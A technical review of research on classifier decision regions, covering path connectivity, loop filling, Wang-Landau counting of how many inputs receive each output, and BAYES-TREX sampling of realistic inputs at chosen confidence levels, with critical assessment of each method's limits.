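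For pairs of real ImageNet photographs and a GoogLeNet classifier, one adjustment was typically enough. The adjusted image looked almost the same as B, with changes of at most 1 to 5 per cent of the brightest pixel value. Vrabel and colleagues note that their adjustment resembles the way researchers make adversarial examples. Low-loss paths are therefore easy to find partly because the kind of tiny change that can make a classifier mislabel an image can also lower the loss at a point where it is high.

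The researchers also joined two synthesised images that GoogLeNet labels as golf balls. One partly resembled a golf ball, while the other contained only fine-grained noise. A single adjustment was again enough. This suggests that some meaningless images lie in the same connected piece as recognisable ones, but the evidence is a single chosen pair.

Paths to adversarial examples were more complicated and needed several adjustments. Along 5,000 straight lines between real images of the same class, the classifier's confidence typically fell by a factor of 1.6 below its confidence in the less confident image. Along 5,000 lines from a real image to an adversarial one, it typically fell by a factor of about 200.

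Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, which plots the loss along the line between a new image and a reference image of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 93.7 per cent of test cases for one advanced attack, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best existing detector. For a simple attack, it classified only 69.8 per cent correctly. The benchmark contained no images made by Level Set Traversal. Those may be hard to detect this way, because if an attacker used the reference image as the source, confidence would not dip along the line between it and the final image.

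### Untrained networks and the percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues repeated the procedure on a ResNet-18 with random weights. An untrained network has no meaningful classes, so they synthesised two inputs that it gave the same label with a loss below 0.0005. After two rounds of adjustments, a path of four straight segments joined the two inputs with a loss below 0.001 throughout. They had tried GoogLeNet first, but the search for suitable inputs did not converge.

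They suggest that such paths exist because of the geometry of high-dimensional space, and support this with percolation theory, which began as a model of porous materials. If each cell of a large two-dimensional grid is filled at random with probability p, the filled cells form a cluster that spans the grid only if p exceeds about 0.59. In higher dimensions, each cell has more neighbours, and the threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

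To apply this to a network, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes within any of them, and label each cube by the range in which its output falls. They assume that the labels are independent and that each cube has a given label with probability p. With d input values, the chance P that a cube with this label belongs to the giant cluster then approximately satisfies

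P = 1 − exp(−dpP).

If dp is 0.5, the only solution is P = 0, so there is no giant cluster. If dp is 2, P is 0.80, and if dp is 5, P is 0.993. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even a label shared by 1 per cent of cubes gives a dp of about 31, and nearly all the cubes with that label are connected. The conjecture is that two random inputs with similar predictions are almost always connected in an untrained network, and that the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as d grows.

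Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is unrealistic, because a network's outputs for nearby inputs are strongly correlated. They expect this correlation to help, since neighbouring cubes will share a label more often. But distant cubes with the same label may still not be connected. For example, a classifier might use only one pixel and predict the first class if its value is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Almost all neighbouring cubes would share a label, yet the first class's region would be two separate slabs, however many other pixels the image has. Random networks may rarely behave like this, but a proof would have to rule it out.

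### Filling loops inside a decision region

A region can be connected and still have a hole through it, as a ring does. A connected region is simply connected if every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, every loop can be filled with a surface that stays inside the region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether they could fill loops this way.

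For each loop, they joined four images with the same predicted label in a circuit, using Fawzi and colleagues' path construction. They kept this boundary fixed and filled it with a four-cornered patch whose interior points are weighted averages of the corners. If a patch failed their check, they split it into four smaller ones. Whenever a new interior corner had the wrong label, they moved it slightly until the label was right. They allowed up to 14 rounds of splitting.

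A patch passed if either every point on a grid across it had the right label, or its four corners did and no two of them were more than half a grey level apart. Swaminathan and Akgün measured this distance as a root mean square over all the colour values. They accepted a surface only if all its patches passed. If any patch was still failing after 14 rounds, they counted the loop as unresolved, which doesn't prove that there is a hole.

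They tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on six networks, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and accepted a filling for all 6,000 loops. Depending on the network, between 6.5 and 41.5 per cent of the loops needed no splitting. The average number of patches ranged from about 4,500 to 24,000, and no surface needed more than 10 rounds.

To check that the procedure could fail, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070. A loop that didn't go around the hole passed immediately, whatever the hole's size. A loop around the hole remained unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the procedure missed the hole and accepted the loop.

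The threshold of half a grey level is an average over the image's colour values. Ignoring small differences in how the colour channels are weighted, two corners of an accepted ImageNet patch could differ by about 194 grey levels in one colour value if they were identical everywhere else. The surfaces also pass through detail too fine for this threshold to resolve. Swaminathan and Akgün measured the corrections to interior corners on three surfaces. The largest was less than a twentieth of a grey level, so inputs with the wrong label lay at least that close to the surface. When they checked two surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that had been accepted because they were small enough. The surfaces might have any number of holes at that scale. The finest threshold they tried, an eighth of a grey level, needed 36 times as many patches as a threshold of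 one grey level, and 3 of the 121 surfaces attempted at that setting failed because a corner could not be corrected.

The choice of loops is another limitation. All 24,000 corner images were real photographs, and nothing forced the surfaces to stay within the permitted pixel range. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about the parts of the decision regions that lie between photographs. It can't rule out disconnected parts elsewhere, or holes that these loops don't go around.

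### What training adds

Connectedness alone doesn't show that a network has learned. A network that gave every image the same label would have a single connected region, and Swaminathan and Akgün's untrained CIFAR-100 network came close, assigning one class to all 10,000 test images. Even a linear classifier with random weights has straight paths between images it labels the same, because its decision regions are convex.

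High dimension makes connecting paths easy to find, but the function that the network computes determines whether they exist. The one-pixel classifier above has a disconnected region in any number of dimensions. Swaminathan and Akgün give a similar example for loops. Removing every point where two chosen coordinates have fixed values leaves a space that is connected but contains loops that no surface can fill, however many other coordinates there are. Even before training begins, a network's architecture constrains the function it can compute, and Swaminathan and Akgün cite theorems that relate a network's width to whether it can have disconnected regions.

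Training seems to make the paths and surfaces simpler. To compare networks with more than one usable class, Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average logit from the untrained network's outputs. They accepted all 2,000 loops for the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for the adjusted untrained ones. On average, 82 per cent of the first, unsplit surface had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7 per cent in the untrained ones. However, the adjustment changes the decision regions, and the comparison used different sets of images for the two kinds of network, so training may not account for the whole difference.

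The simplicity of the paths is not closely related to a network's accuracy. In Vrabel and colleagues' experiment, the peaks in loss between synthesised inputs became lower early in training, then levelled off and varied more. One of Swaminathan and Akgün's networks had an accuracy of 42 per cent after three passes through the training data, and needed a median of about 6,500 patches per loop. After 30 passes, its accuracy had risen to 68 per cent, but the median had also risen, to about 16,000 patches.

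A network trained on randomly shuffled labels would make a better comparison than an untrained one. It could memorise its training photographs and would have several well-populated classes without adjustment, but it would have learned nothing that applies to new photographs. If straight lines between same-label photographs were just as likely to stay inside its decision regions, that would be a result of fitting the data, not evidence that a network trained on the correct labels had learned what the members of a class have in common.

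## Counting how many inputs receive each output

Paths and surfaces inside a decision region show how its parts connect, but not how big it is. Similarly, finding an image of static that a classifier labels confidently proves that such images exist, but we have to count them to learn how common they are. The 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set give almost no direct information about how many of the roughly 10^1888 possible images in that format share an output.

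Drawing 10,000 images at random wouldn't help much either. Nearly all of them would look like static. If 10^1000 images shared some output, they would still be only one image in 10^888, and the draw would miss them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, adapted a counting method from physics to this problem. Their classifiers distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and return a single logit, negative for a 0 and positive for a 1. They wanted a histogram of how many images in the whole input space produce each logit, with logits rounded to whole numbers. They call this the output distribution.

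### A method for counting rare states

Physicists face the same difficulty with materials. In a simple model of a magnet, every atom points up or down, and each arrangement of the atoms has an energy. The number of arrangements at each energy is the density of states. Very few arrangements have extreme energies, so random draws almost never include one. The Wang–Landau algorithm, published in 2001, addresses this by favouring energies it has rarely sampled. Liu and colleagues treat an image as the arrangement and the classifier's logit for that image as the energy.

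The algorithm runs a Markov chain and keeps two histograms, both starting at zero. The first, S, is a running estimate of the logarithm of the number of images in each bin. The second, H, counts visits to each bin. At each step, the chain proposes a changed image and either moves to it or stays put. The algorithm then adds a fixed amount, ln f, to S for the current bin and adds one to H for the same bin. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the chain accepts a move with probability min(1, exp(S_old − S_new)). It therefore always accepts a move to a bin with a lower estimate and often rejects a move to a bin with a higher one.

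Suppose there are only 100 inputs, in three bins.

| Bin | Inputs | Share of random draws | Logarithm of the count | Share of visits once S is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 4.5 | 33% |
| B | 9 | 9% | 2.2 | 33% |
| C | 1 | 1% | 0 | 33% |

In this example, ln f is 1. The chain probably starts in A, and after three steps there the estimates are 3, 0 and 0. If it now proposes the single input in C, it accepts, and C's estimate rises to 1. It would then accept a proposed move back to A with probability exp(1 − 3), or 14 per cent. If it rejects that move, C's estimate rises to 2 and the probability of accepting the next such move rises to 37 per cent. Visits even out only when the differences between the estimates match the differences between the logarithms of the true counts. For example, final estimates of 12.5, 10.2 and 8.0 correspond to counts in the ratio 90 to 9 to 1, and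 the known total of 100 then gives the counts.

The chain runs until H is roughly flat. Liu and colleagues count H as flat when the gap between the most and least visited bins is smaller than the average number of visits. Visits of 40, 30 and 20 would pass, while 70, 15 and 5 would not. The algorithm then resets H to zero, halves ln f, keeps S and starts another iteration. Large increments push the chain out of crowded bins quickly, and smaller ones refine the estimate later.

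One drawback is that S changes at every step, so the chain never samples from a fixed distribution during an iteration. Multicanonical sampling, a related method, keeps its weights fixed during each run, and Weigel (2024) lists always being in equilibrium as one of its advantages.

### Adding the classifier's gradient

The original algorithm changes one random pixel at a time, which almost never turns static into anything with structure. Liu and colleagues use the classifier's gradient to choose better changes. They interpolate between the bins of S so that S has a slope at every logit. They then combine that slope with the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels to estimate how much each possible pixel change would lower S. The chain picks a change at random, with higher probability for changes that should lead to less-visited outputs.

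These proposals are lopsided, so the acceptance rule has to correct for them:

A = min(1, exp(S_old − S_new) × q(old | new) / q(new | old)),

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new image from the old one. Suppose a move takes the chain from a bin with an estimate of 5 to one with an estimate of 3. The first factor is exp(2), or 7.4. If the chain is ten times less likely to propose the reverse move, the second factor is 0.1, and it accepts with a probability of 74 per cent. Without the correction, the counts would favour images that the gradient makes easy to reach, and the histogram would partly describe the method.

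The two methods that the sampler combines both have proofs of convergence, but Liu and colleagues have none for the combination, so they tested it on a problem small enough to count every input. They shrank the 0s and 1s in MNIST to 5 by 5 pixels and made every pixel black or white, which leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possible images. A small convolutional network classified 99.7 per cent of the test images correctly. After normalisation, the sampler's histogram almost exactly matched the one from running every possible image through the network.

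The histogram had one broad peak centred near a logit of −5, so the network labelled most of the 34 million images as 0s. The researchers had expected a tall peak of meaningless images at a logit of zero, where the network is undecided, and a small peak of real digits on either side.

### What two digit networks do with the whole input space

For full-sized digits, Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (CNN), which classified 97.8 per cent of the test digits correctly, and a ResNet-18, which classified all of them correctly.

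The CNN's histogram peaks at a logit of about −55 and falls steadily from there up to 18, the highest logit the sampler reached. The test digits lie between −20 and 12. At −55, the network gives the label "1" a probability of about 10^−24, so it classifies static as a 0 with more confidence than any real 0 in the test set. This CNN therefore makes confident errors on nearly every possible picture, similar to those seen with fooling images.

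Using the gradient made sampling much faster. The new sampler covered the whole range within two iterations, while the original algorithm spent about ten days and 60 million steps between −55 and −53.

The direction of the trend may well be right, but the exact counts aren't reliable. According to the paper, images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer than those near −55. There are only e^4347 images in total, so this would leave far less than one image with a logit of 18, yet the sampler had found some. The published histogram comes from the fifth iteration, and its estimates can't have converged near a logit of 18. The match on 34 million tiny images therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on large ones.

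Liu and colleagues also inspected images from the upper part of the logit range, which they divided into groups five logits wide. They drew 200 images from each group, making 50,000 pixel changes between draws to avoid near copies. They found no recognisable digit among the hundreds they inspected, even at logits where real digits lie. If 200 independent draws from a group contain no digit, the share of digits in that group is probably below 1.5 per cent, but 200 draws are too few to distinguish a share of 1 per cent from one in 10^500.

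For ResNet-18, the first iteration found images with logits from about −220 to −33, and again none were recognisable. The histogram dropped sharply near −33, so the researchers sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately. The sampler took a long time to reach some of the logits that real digits receive. Because it was still converging, Liu and colleagues drew no conclusions about how many images ResNet-18 assigns to each output.

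### Dark backgrounds and high logits

For both networks, more of the sampled images had a black background as the logit rose towards "1", though ResNet-18's images had wider noisy borders. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely heavily on the background. As an explanation, they conjecture that the images in the crowded part of the histogram are closer to real 0s than to real 1s. Random noise had an average pixel distance of 0.312 from the 0s and 0.324 from the 1s. These distances differ by less than 4 per cent, and closeness in pixels does not necessarily determine a network's output. The researchers call for more rigorous experiments.

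The CNN's design suggests a more specific explanation. The network computes features of small patches, averages each feature over the whole image and combines the averages into the logit. The logit is therefore an average of patch scores, and the patches' positions hardly matter. A handwritten 1 usually has less ink than a 0, and so more black patches, which means the proportion of black patches separates the two digits fairly well. A network that relied on this cue would give a very negative logit to static, which has almost no black patches, and a high logit to a mostly black picture, whether or not it contained a stroke. This explanation is less convincing for ResNet-18, whose features depend on much larger areas of the picture.

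How the networks receive an image may also matter. Liu and colleagues encoded each of the 256 grey levels as a separate category, so nothing in the design makes levels 120 and 121 similar. Real digits are mostly black and white, with the levels in between mainly at the edges of strokes, while all levels are equally common in static. The response to static therefore depends largely on weights that matter much less for real digits, and a CNN that received brightness as a single number might classify static differently.

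### Estimating precision and recall with human ratings

A histogram of logits doesn't show which of the counted images are labelled correctly. In *OmniInput*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) added human ratings to estimate precision and recall over the whole input space. Precision is the share of images labelled "1" that are 1s, and recall is the share of all 1s that the classifier labels "1".

The researchers first sample images from each of 200 to 600 logit bins. People then rate each image from 0, for nothing like a 1, to 1, for a perfect match, and the average rating in a bin is r(z). Liu and colleagues report that 40 to 50 ratings per bin are enough for a stable result. If ρ(z) is the number of images in the bin with logit z, and the classifier answers "1" for logits of at least λ, then

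precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), over all bins with z ≥ λ.

The numerator estimates how many 1s the classifier labels as 1s. The total number of 1s in the input space is unknown but the same for every classifier, so the numerator alone can be used as an unscaled recall to compare classifiers.

Because bin sizes differ so much, the fullest bin above the threshold practically determines the precision. Suppose 10^1000 images have a logit of 10 and none is a 1, while 10^990 have a logit of 11 and 90 per cent are 1s. Precision is then 0.9 with the threshold at 11, but about 10^−10 with the threshold at 10.

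Recall has a more serious problem, because its estimate can be wrong by any factor when the ratings miss rare 1s in a large bin. Suppose one bin contains 10^1000 images and one in 10^100 of them is a 1, which makes 10^900 1s. A second bin contains 10^800 images, nearly all 1s. Fifty ratings from the first bin will all be zero, so the formula counts only the 1s in the second bin, about one in 10^100 of those the classifier accepted. The error barely changes precision, because the true share of 1s in the first bin is already close to zero.

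| Network | Training | Accuracy on test 0s and 1s | Sampled images with high logits | Result over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 97.87% | Black backgrounds, hardly any digits | Precision near zero |
| CNN | With added noise | 99.33% | Hardly any digits | Precision near zero |
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0s with black and white swapped | Second best |
| ResNet | With added noise | 99.95% | 1s covered in noise | Probably the best |
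| ResNet | Generative, on 1s only | – | Clearer 1s, with little variation in the noise | Fairly good precision, low recall |

The fully connected network and the noise-trained ResNet have the same test accuracy, but the images they classify as 1s look quite different, which the test score doesn't show. The ranking of the networks is less reliable than this finding. The fully connected network came second, although the researchers think it probably represents a 1 as an inverted 0. The hole of an inverted 0 is a bright upright shape in the middle of the picture, which a lenient rater could accept as a 1. People gave this network's images an average rating of 0.73 at a logit of 17, and still gave about 0.2 at logits near −20, where the network classifies the image as a 0 with near certainty. A common automatic measure of image quality ranked these bins in the opposite order, so it couldn't have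 replaced the raters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adding noise to the training images can help a great deal. They left out an ordinarily trained ResNet because of the sampling problems in the earlier paper, so there is no comparison to establish this for the ResNet. For the CNN, noise raised the test accuracy but left the precision near zero. The added noise was also uniform, the kind that fills most of the input space, so the networks were trained on something close to what they were tested on.

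One argument for *OmniInput* is that the choice of test set can change which network scores best. Liu and colleagues paired MNIST's 1s with five different sets of negative examples and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect ranking. The noise-trained ResNet scored higher than the fully connected network on one set of letters and digits (95.1 against 90.7), but slightly lower on pictures of clothing (99.1 against 99.4). With QMNIST, an enlarged reconstruction of MNIST's test set, every network scored between 13.8 and 16.5, probably because of a labelling error. QMNIST contains thousands of genuine 1s, and if all of them count as negatives, even a perfect detector of 1s scores about 14 per cent.

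### Photographs and sentences

Liu and colleagues also tried larger problems, starting with a ResNet that separates two CIFAR-10 classes. The sampled images were unrecognisable at every logit they inspected. A conventional MCMC sampler produced similar images, which is some evidence that they reflect the network and not just the Wang–Landau chain. For ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-10 (88 per cent accuracy) and CIFAR-100 (62 per cent), many meaningless images received the same near-certain confidence as test photographs. The estimated precision for CIFAR-10 was zero.

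For text, the researchers sampled word sequences for DistilBERT, a small language network they had trained to recognise positive film reviews with 91 per cent accuracy. The sequences that scored strongly positive were strings of unrelated words, including a few such as "dazzling", "refreshing" or "beautifully". The researchers infer that the network relies on positive keywords and not on grammar. The samples show that keywords are enough for a strongly positive score. But almost no random word sequence is grammatical, so the samples can't show whether the network also uses grammar when a sentence has some, as in "not at all refreshing".

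*OmniInput* acknowledges that people may disagree about an image or a sentence, and Liu and colleagues checked this only on a small scale, with two people rating the same texts. The paper also notes that larger networks need better samplers, and that it is hard to test one network on images sampled from another, because the images that dominate a bin for one network may be a negligible part of any bin for the other.

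### What equal counting measures

All of these results give every possible combination of pixel values the same weight. Liu and colleagues take this rule from physics, where it is called the principle of equal a priori probabilities, and defend it by arguing that every possible input is equally important to the evaluation. Their example is a driverless car that encounters a noise-like pattern planted to interfere with its reading of a stop sign.

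The rule has some advantages. It doesn't require choosing a dataset, and the total number of inputs is the same for every classifier of the same kind of image. It also distinguishes a classifier with a few bizarre errors from one that is confidently wrong about nearly everything outside its training data.

Nearly all possible MNIST-sized images look like even grey static. More than 99 per cent have an average grey level between 120 and 135, on a scale from 0 to 255, because 784 independent pixels average out. The tall peak at −55 therefore reflects the CNN's response to static, and running a handful of random images through the network would have located it. The sampler is worth running only for the bins that random draws never reach.

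The same arithmetic affects the recall figures. If the strokes in one drawing of a 1 stay within the 20 brightest grey levels and the background within the 20 darkest, the drawing has 20^784, or about 10^1020, clean versions. If the strokes can take any level in the upper half of the scale and the background any level in the lower half, it has 128^784, or about 10^1652, versions, all still legible. That is about 10^632 noisy versions for each clean one, so a network that recognised every clean 1 and no noisy one would have a recall of almost zero. This may be why the generative ResNet, whose images were clearer 1s, had much lower recall than the one trained on noise.

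The share of inputs that receive a label also depends on how pictures are stored. In the three-pixel classifier, the first label covers 75 per cent of the cube when each pixel value is a brightness. Many image formats store something closer to the square root of brightness. If we stored the pixels that way and gave every stored value equal weight, the same label would cover 65 per cent, even though the classifier and its label for each picture would not change.

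A classifier in use should be judged by how often it errs on the inputs it receives, which are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Two classifiers could agree on every legible digit and have completely different histograms. Adding a step that detects static and returns a logit of zero, for example, would move the peak from −55 to 0 without changing any answer about handwriting. The driverless car example doesn't justify counting all inputs equally, because an attacker chooses a pattern instead of drawing one at random, and needs only one that works. Equal counting can matter for ordinary inputs when it reveals cues that the classifier also uses on them. If dark backgrounds also push predictions for real digits towards "1", the CNN has a fault that affects its use, but only an experiment on real digits could establish that.

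A count can use a different rule. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) also uses gradients to estimate the probability of rare events, but the event is a network failing when its input is randomly corrupted. That probability covers disturbances around inputs the network might receive, so it is more directly relevant to reliability. A count could also weight images by how realistic they are, as Booth and colleagues do.

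Later work from Liu's group has moved away from trying to cover all possible inputs. The revised *OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a subtitle that refers to "Internet-Scale Data", and its abstract describes evaluation over "an input space", whereas the first version was meant to cover all possible inputs. In *Model-diff* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues compare two language models by sampling token sequences that are fairly predictable under at least one of them and counting the sequences by how far the models' predictions differ. They rejected the set of all possible sequences as "not ideal" because most are random tokens that are no use for analysis.

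## Sampling realistic inputs at a chosen confidence, compared with searching the test set

Liu and colleagues gave every combination of pixel values the same weight, so static dominated their counts. An alternative is to weight each image by how likely a classifier is to encounter it. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach, building on their 2020 sampling method. The user chooses an input distribution and a confidence, and the method draws images that are likely under that distribution and that the classifier assigns roughly that confidence. If a classifier distinguishes corgis from loaves of bread, for example, a target of 50 per cent for each should produce plausible images of something between the two. An ordinary search might instead return a photograph of a loaf with a few pixels altered.

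### From a target confidence to a distribution over images

Let f(x) be the list of class probabilities that the classifier returns for image x, let t be the target list, and let p(x) be the probability of the image under the input distribution. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | f(x) = t) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = t | x).

A classifier always returns the same probabilities for the same image, so the last factor is 1 if those probabilities match the target exactly and 0 if they don't. The formula therefore restricts the input distribution to the prediction level set.

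MCMC can't sample this distribution directly, because random moves never land on a set as thin as the rectangle inside the three-pixel cube. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a kind of MCMC that uses the gradient of the score to choose its moves, doesn't help, because the score and its gradient are zero everywhere outside the level set.

Booth and colleagues solve this by widening the level set. They treat each class probability as if they had measured it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and look for images whose noisy measurement would equal the target. The score of an image becomes

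p(x) · exp(−Σ (f_i(x) − t_i)² / (2σ²)).

They set σ to 0.05 in all their experiments. If the target is full confidence in one class, only that class needs to be in the sum. An image with 95 per cent confidence then gets 61 per cent of the weight of a perfect match, one with 90 per cent gets 14 per cent, and one with 80 per cent gets 0.03 per cent. The sampler accepts near misses, but it rarely accepts images far from the target unless they are thousands of times more likely under the input distribution. In the three-pixel case, about 24 per cent of the cube has a confidence within 0.05 of the rectangle's 0.73, so even unguided random moves would often land in that range.

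For images that are ambiguous between two classes, the researchers aim for a difference of 0 between the two classes' probabilities, and for the smaller of the two to exceed every other class's probability by 0.5. Using only these two quantities keeps the calculation simple however many classes there are.

A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the exact level set but makes them harder to find. With a very large σ, the samples just follow the input distribution. Booth and colleagues' 2020 version used a different kind of noise, which was about three times as wide at confidences near 50 per cent. They tried it on simple drawings of houses and rockets, each a triangle on top of a rectangle. With a target of 99.9 per cent, the sampled houses averaged only 94.9 per cent confidence. In the later work, the average was at least 99.8 per cent for every MNIST digit.

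### Sampling descriptions instead of pixels

Nobody has a formula for the probability that a given grid of pixels is a handwritten digit, so Booth and colleagues run the chain on a short description z and turn each one into an image x = g(z). The score is the same as before, with p(z) in place of p(x).

One of the datasets is CLEVR, which contains computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The description lists the objects and their properties, such as position and colour, and rendering software draws the picture. The software provides no gradients, so the sampler uses simple random moves.

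For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the description is a latent vector of five numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The researchers turn it into an image with either a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a variational autoencoder (VAE). A GAN's generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A VAE learns to compress each training image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. Training also keeps the distribution of these vectors close to normal, so the decoder, the part that rebuilds images, can make new ones from random vectors. The GAN's generator and the VAE's decoder are both differentiable, so the researchers can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

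As a first check, they used a GAN trained on all ten classes to sample high-confidence images. Every example they display shows the right digit or type of clothing. Liu and colleagues' small digit network, however, labelled most possible images as 0s with near certainty. The networks differ, but the input distribution alone could explain the different results, since a generator trained on digits rarely produces images that look like static.

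Intermediate targets can suggest which features affect the prediction. As the target moves from "8" to "9", the lower loop of the sampled digits shrinks into a stroke. Most samples between "T-shirt" and "trousers" have short sleeves and two separate legs, and the legs appear even when the target confidence for trousers is only 10 per cent.

### Leaving a class out of the input distribution

If the input distribution includes 8s, nearly all confident samples for "8" will be real 8s, because these are much more common than errors. To find errors, Booth and colleagues train the generator on every digit except 8 and again sample inputs that the classifier labels "8" with full confidence. The generator should now produce no 8s, so every confident sample is an error.

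With CLEVR, the researchers can ensure that a scene contains no cubes by leaving them out of the scene description. In one such scene, with three cylinders and two spheres, the classifier was 93.5 per cent confident that there was one cube. Removing a shiny red cylinder lowered the confidence to 29.0 per cent. In another scene, with only cylinders and cubes, it was 97.1 per cent confident that there was one sphere, and removing a small red cylinder lowered this to 0.1 per cent. Errors were expected, since the classifier's accuracy was only about 60 per cent, but redrawing the scene without one object let the researchers test which object caused a particular error instead of guessing from the picture.

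On FashionMNIST, most confident errors were between similar items, such as sneakers and ankle boots, but the classifier also labelled chunky shoes as bags, which was less expected. On MNIST, it labelled some thin 8s as 1s and some 6s and 9s as 4s. The researchers remark that people might make the same mistakes. Some of these images may therefore not be errors. Leaving a class out of a GAN's training images doesn't guarantee that the GAN can't produce it. A GAN that has never seen a 4, for example, can still draw a 9 with an open top, which people might reasonably call a 4.

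The input distribution can also include objects that were not in the classifier's training data. The researchers removed cubes from the CLEVR descriptions, added cones, and sampled scenes that the classifier labelled as containing one cube, with an average confidence of 98.3 per cent. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an output, confirmed that the classifier mistook cones for cubes. In similar tests, it also mistook cones for cylinders and spheres.

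### Searching the test set for the same cases

Booth and colleagues searched the test sets for comparable images. They counted an image as ambiguous if any two of the ten classes (45 possible pairs) each had a confidence between 40 and 60 per cent. They counted an error as confident if the wrong label had a confidence of at least 85 per cent.

| Target | Found in the test set | Found by sampling |
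|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digits | 12 images, covering 10 pairs | 38 pairs |
| Ambiguous clothing | 162 images, covering 12 pairs | 28 pairs |
| Confident errors on digits | 84 images, 24 of them judged genuine | Errors for all 10 labels |
| Confident errors on clothing | 802 images, with 51 of the 93 inspected judged genuine | Errors for 9 of 10 labels |
| Confident errors on CLEVR scenes | 28 images, none for "two cylinders" | Errors for all 4 targets tried |

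Sampling clearly covered more pairs, but it also used more images. The MNIST and FashionMNIST test sets have 10,000 images each, while the sampler drew 2,000 per run, or 90,000 per dataset if each of the 45 pairs had its own run. A better baseline would be to draw 90,000 random images from the same generator and keep the ambiguous ones. Booth and colleagues compared targeted sampling with random draws in the 2020 house-and-rocket experiment, and targeted sampling found many more ambiguous drawings.

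The number of genuine errors on digits is more doubtful. Booth and colleagues relabelled the 84 images by hand and judged that 60 had the wrong label in the dataset, which left 24 mistakes by the classifier. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found far fewer wrong labels. They used an algorithm to select the 100 MNIST test images with the most doubtful labels and showed each to five people. At least three people agreed with the original label for 85 of the images, which left 15 probable label errors.

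The algorithm may have missed some wrong labels, but it would have had to miss at least 45 for both counts to be right. If the true number of wrong labels is close to 15, at least 69 of the 84 images are real classifier errors. Some of the disagreement may be over badly written digits that don't look like what the writer intended. In any case, the test set probably contains more useful errors than the comparison suggests.

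The FashionMNIST test set contains many genuine classifier errors, even by the researchers' own count. They inspected ten confident errors from each class, except trousers, which had only three, and judged 42 of the 93 images to be mislabelled (52 according to an appendix). That leaves 51 genuine errors. If that proportion is typical, the full set of 802 confident errors includes more than 400 genuine ones. This estimate is rough because the researchers inspected ten images from nearly every class, regardless of how many errors the class had.

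Booth and colleagues also sampled images of bags that a classifier confidently labelled as ankle boots. That classifier had learned only five kinds of clothing, which did not include bags. The test set's confusion matrix, a table of how often each class receives each label, contains no such error, but it appears to describe the ordinary ten-class classifier, which had trained on bags. One could test whether sampling was necessary by running FashionMNIST's real bags through the five-class classifier.

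Cones are a stronger example, because CLEVR has no pictures of them. The scenes wrongly labelled as having two cylinders also have no counterpart among the 15,000 CLEVR test images, but the sampler reached an average confidence of only 54.5 per cent for that target.

### How the generator affects what the sampler finds

The sampler found its 38 digit pairs and 28 clothing pairs with a VAE, but it rarely found ambiguous images with a GAN, which produces sharper images that are closer to real ones. The GAN's Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, was 11.8 on MNIST, compared with 72.3 for the VAE.

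The 2020 experiments had already shown that the ambiguous images depend on the generator. When Booth and colleagues sampled for images that the classifier would assign to all ten digit classes with equal confidence, the VAE produced faint images that looked like several overlaid digits. The GAN produced fewer than ten distinct images in the final sample, and some looked like neat handwriting but not like any digit. They attributed the small number of distinct images to an overconfident classifier but didn't test this.

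In the later work, Booth and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the GAN's latent space is hard for MCMC to explore, or the classifier is rarely undecided about sharp, realistic images. To find out which was right, they trained a new classifier to split its confidence equally between the correct digit and the next one, so that every 0 should get 50 per cent for "0" and 50 per cent for "1". With the same GAN, the sampler now found ambiguous images for all ten pairs of neighbouring digits. They concluded that the original classifier is rarely undecided about sharp, realistic images.

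The experiment shows that the sampler can work in this GAN's latent space. It is weaker evidence that the sampler can find small targets, because the new classifier is undecided about every 0, and 0s might make up a tenth of the latent space. With an ordinary classifier, the ambiguous images are confined to a thin layer between digits. This layer must exist, because small changes in the latent vector produce small changes in the image and in the classifier's probabilities. On any path from a confident 1 to a confident 7, the top label must change somewhere, and at that point two classes are tied for first place. The sampler therefore fails because these images are rare or hard to reach, not because none exist.

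Only 12 of the 10,000 real digits in the test set were ambiguous, which agrees with what the sampler found using the more realistic generator. Much of the VAE's advantage may come from blurry images that a classifier would seldom receive. These images lie on the decision boundary, but they are of little use for estimating how often the classifier's predictions will be ambiguous in practice.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured the generator's effect on errors more directly. They ran the same evolutionary search on the latent vectors of a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise. The search started from a correctly classified image and altered its latent vector until the classifier's label changed. Two people then judged each result. The table shows how many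 of the misclassified images people still placed in the original class when the search used the larger of two step sizes.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
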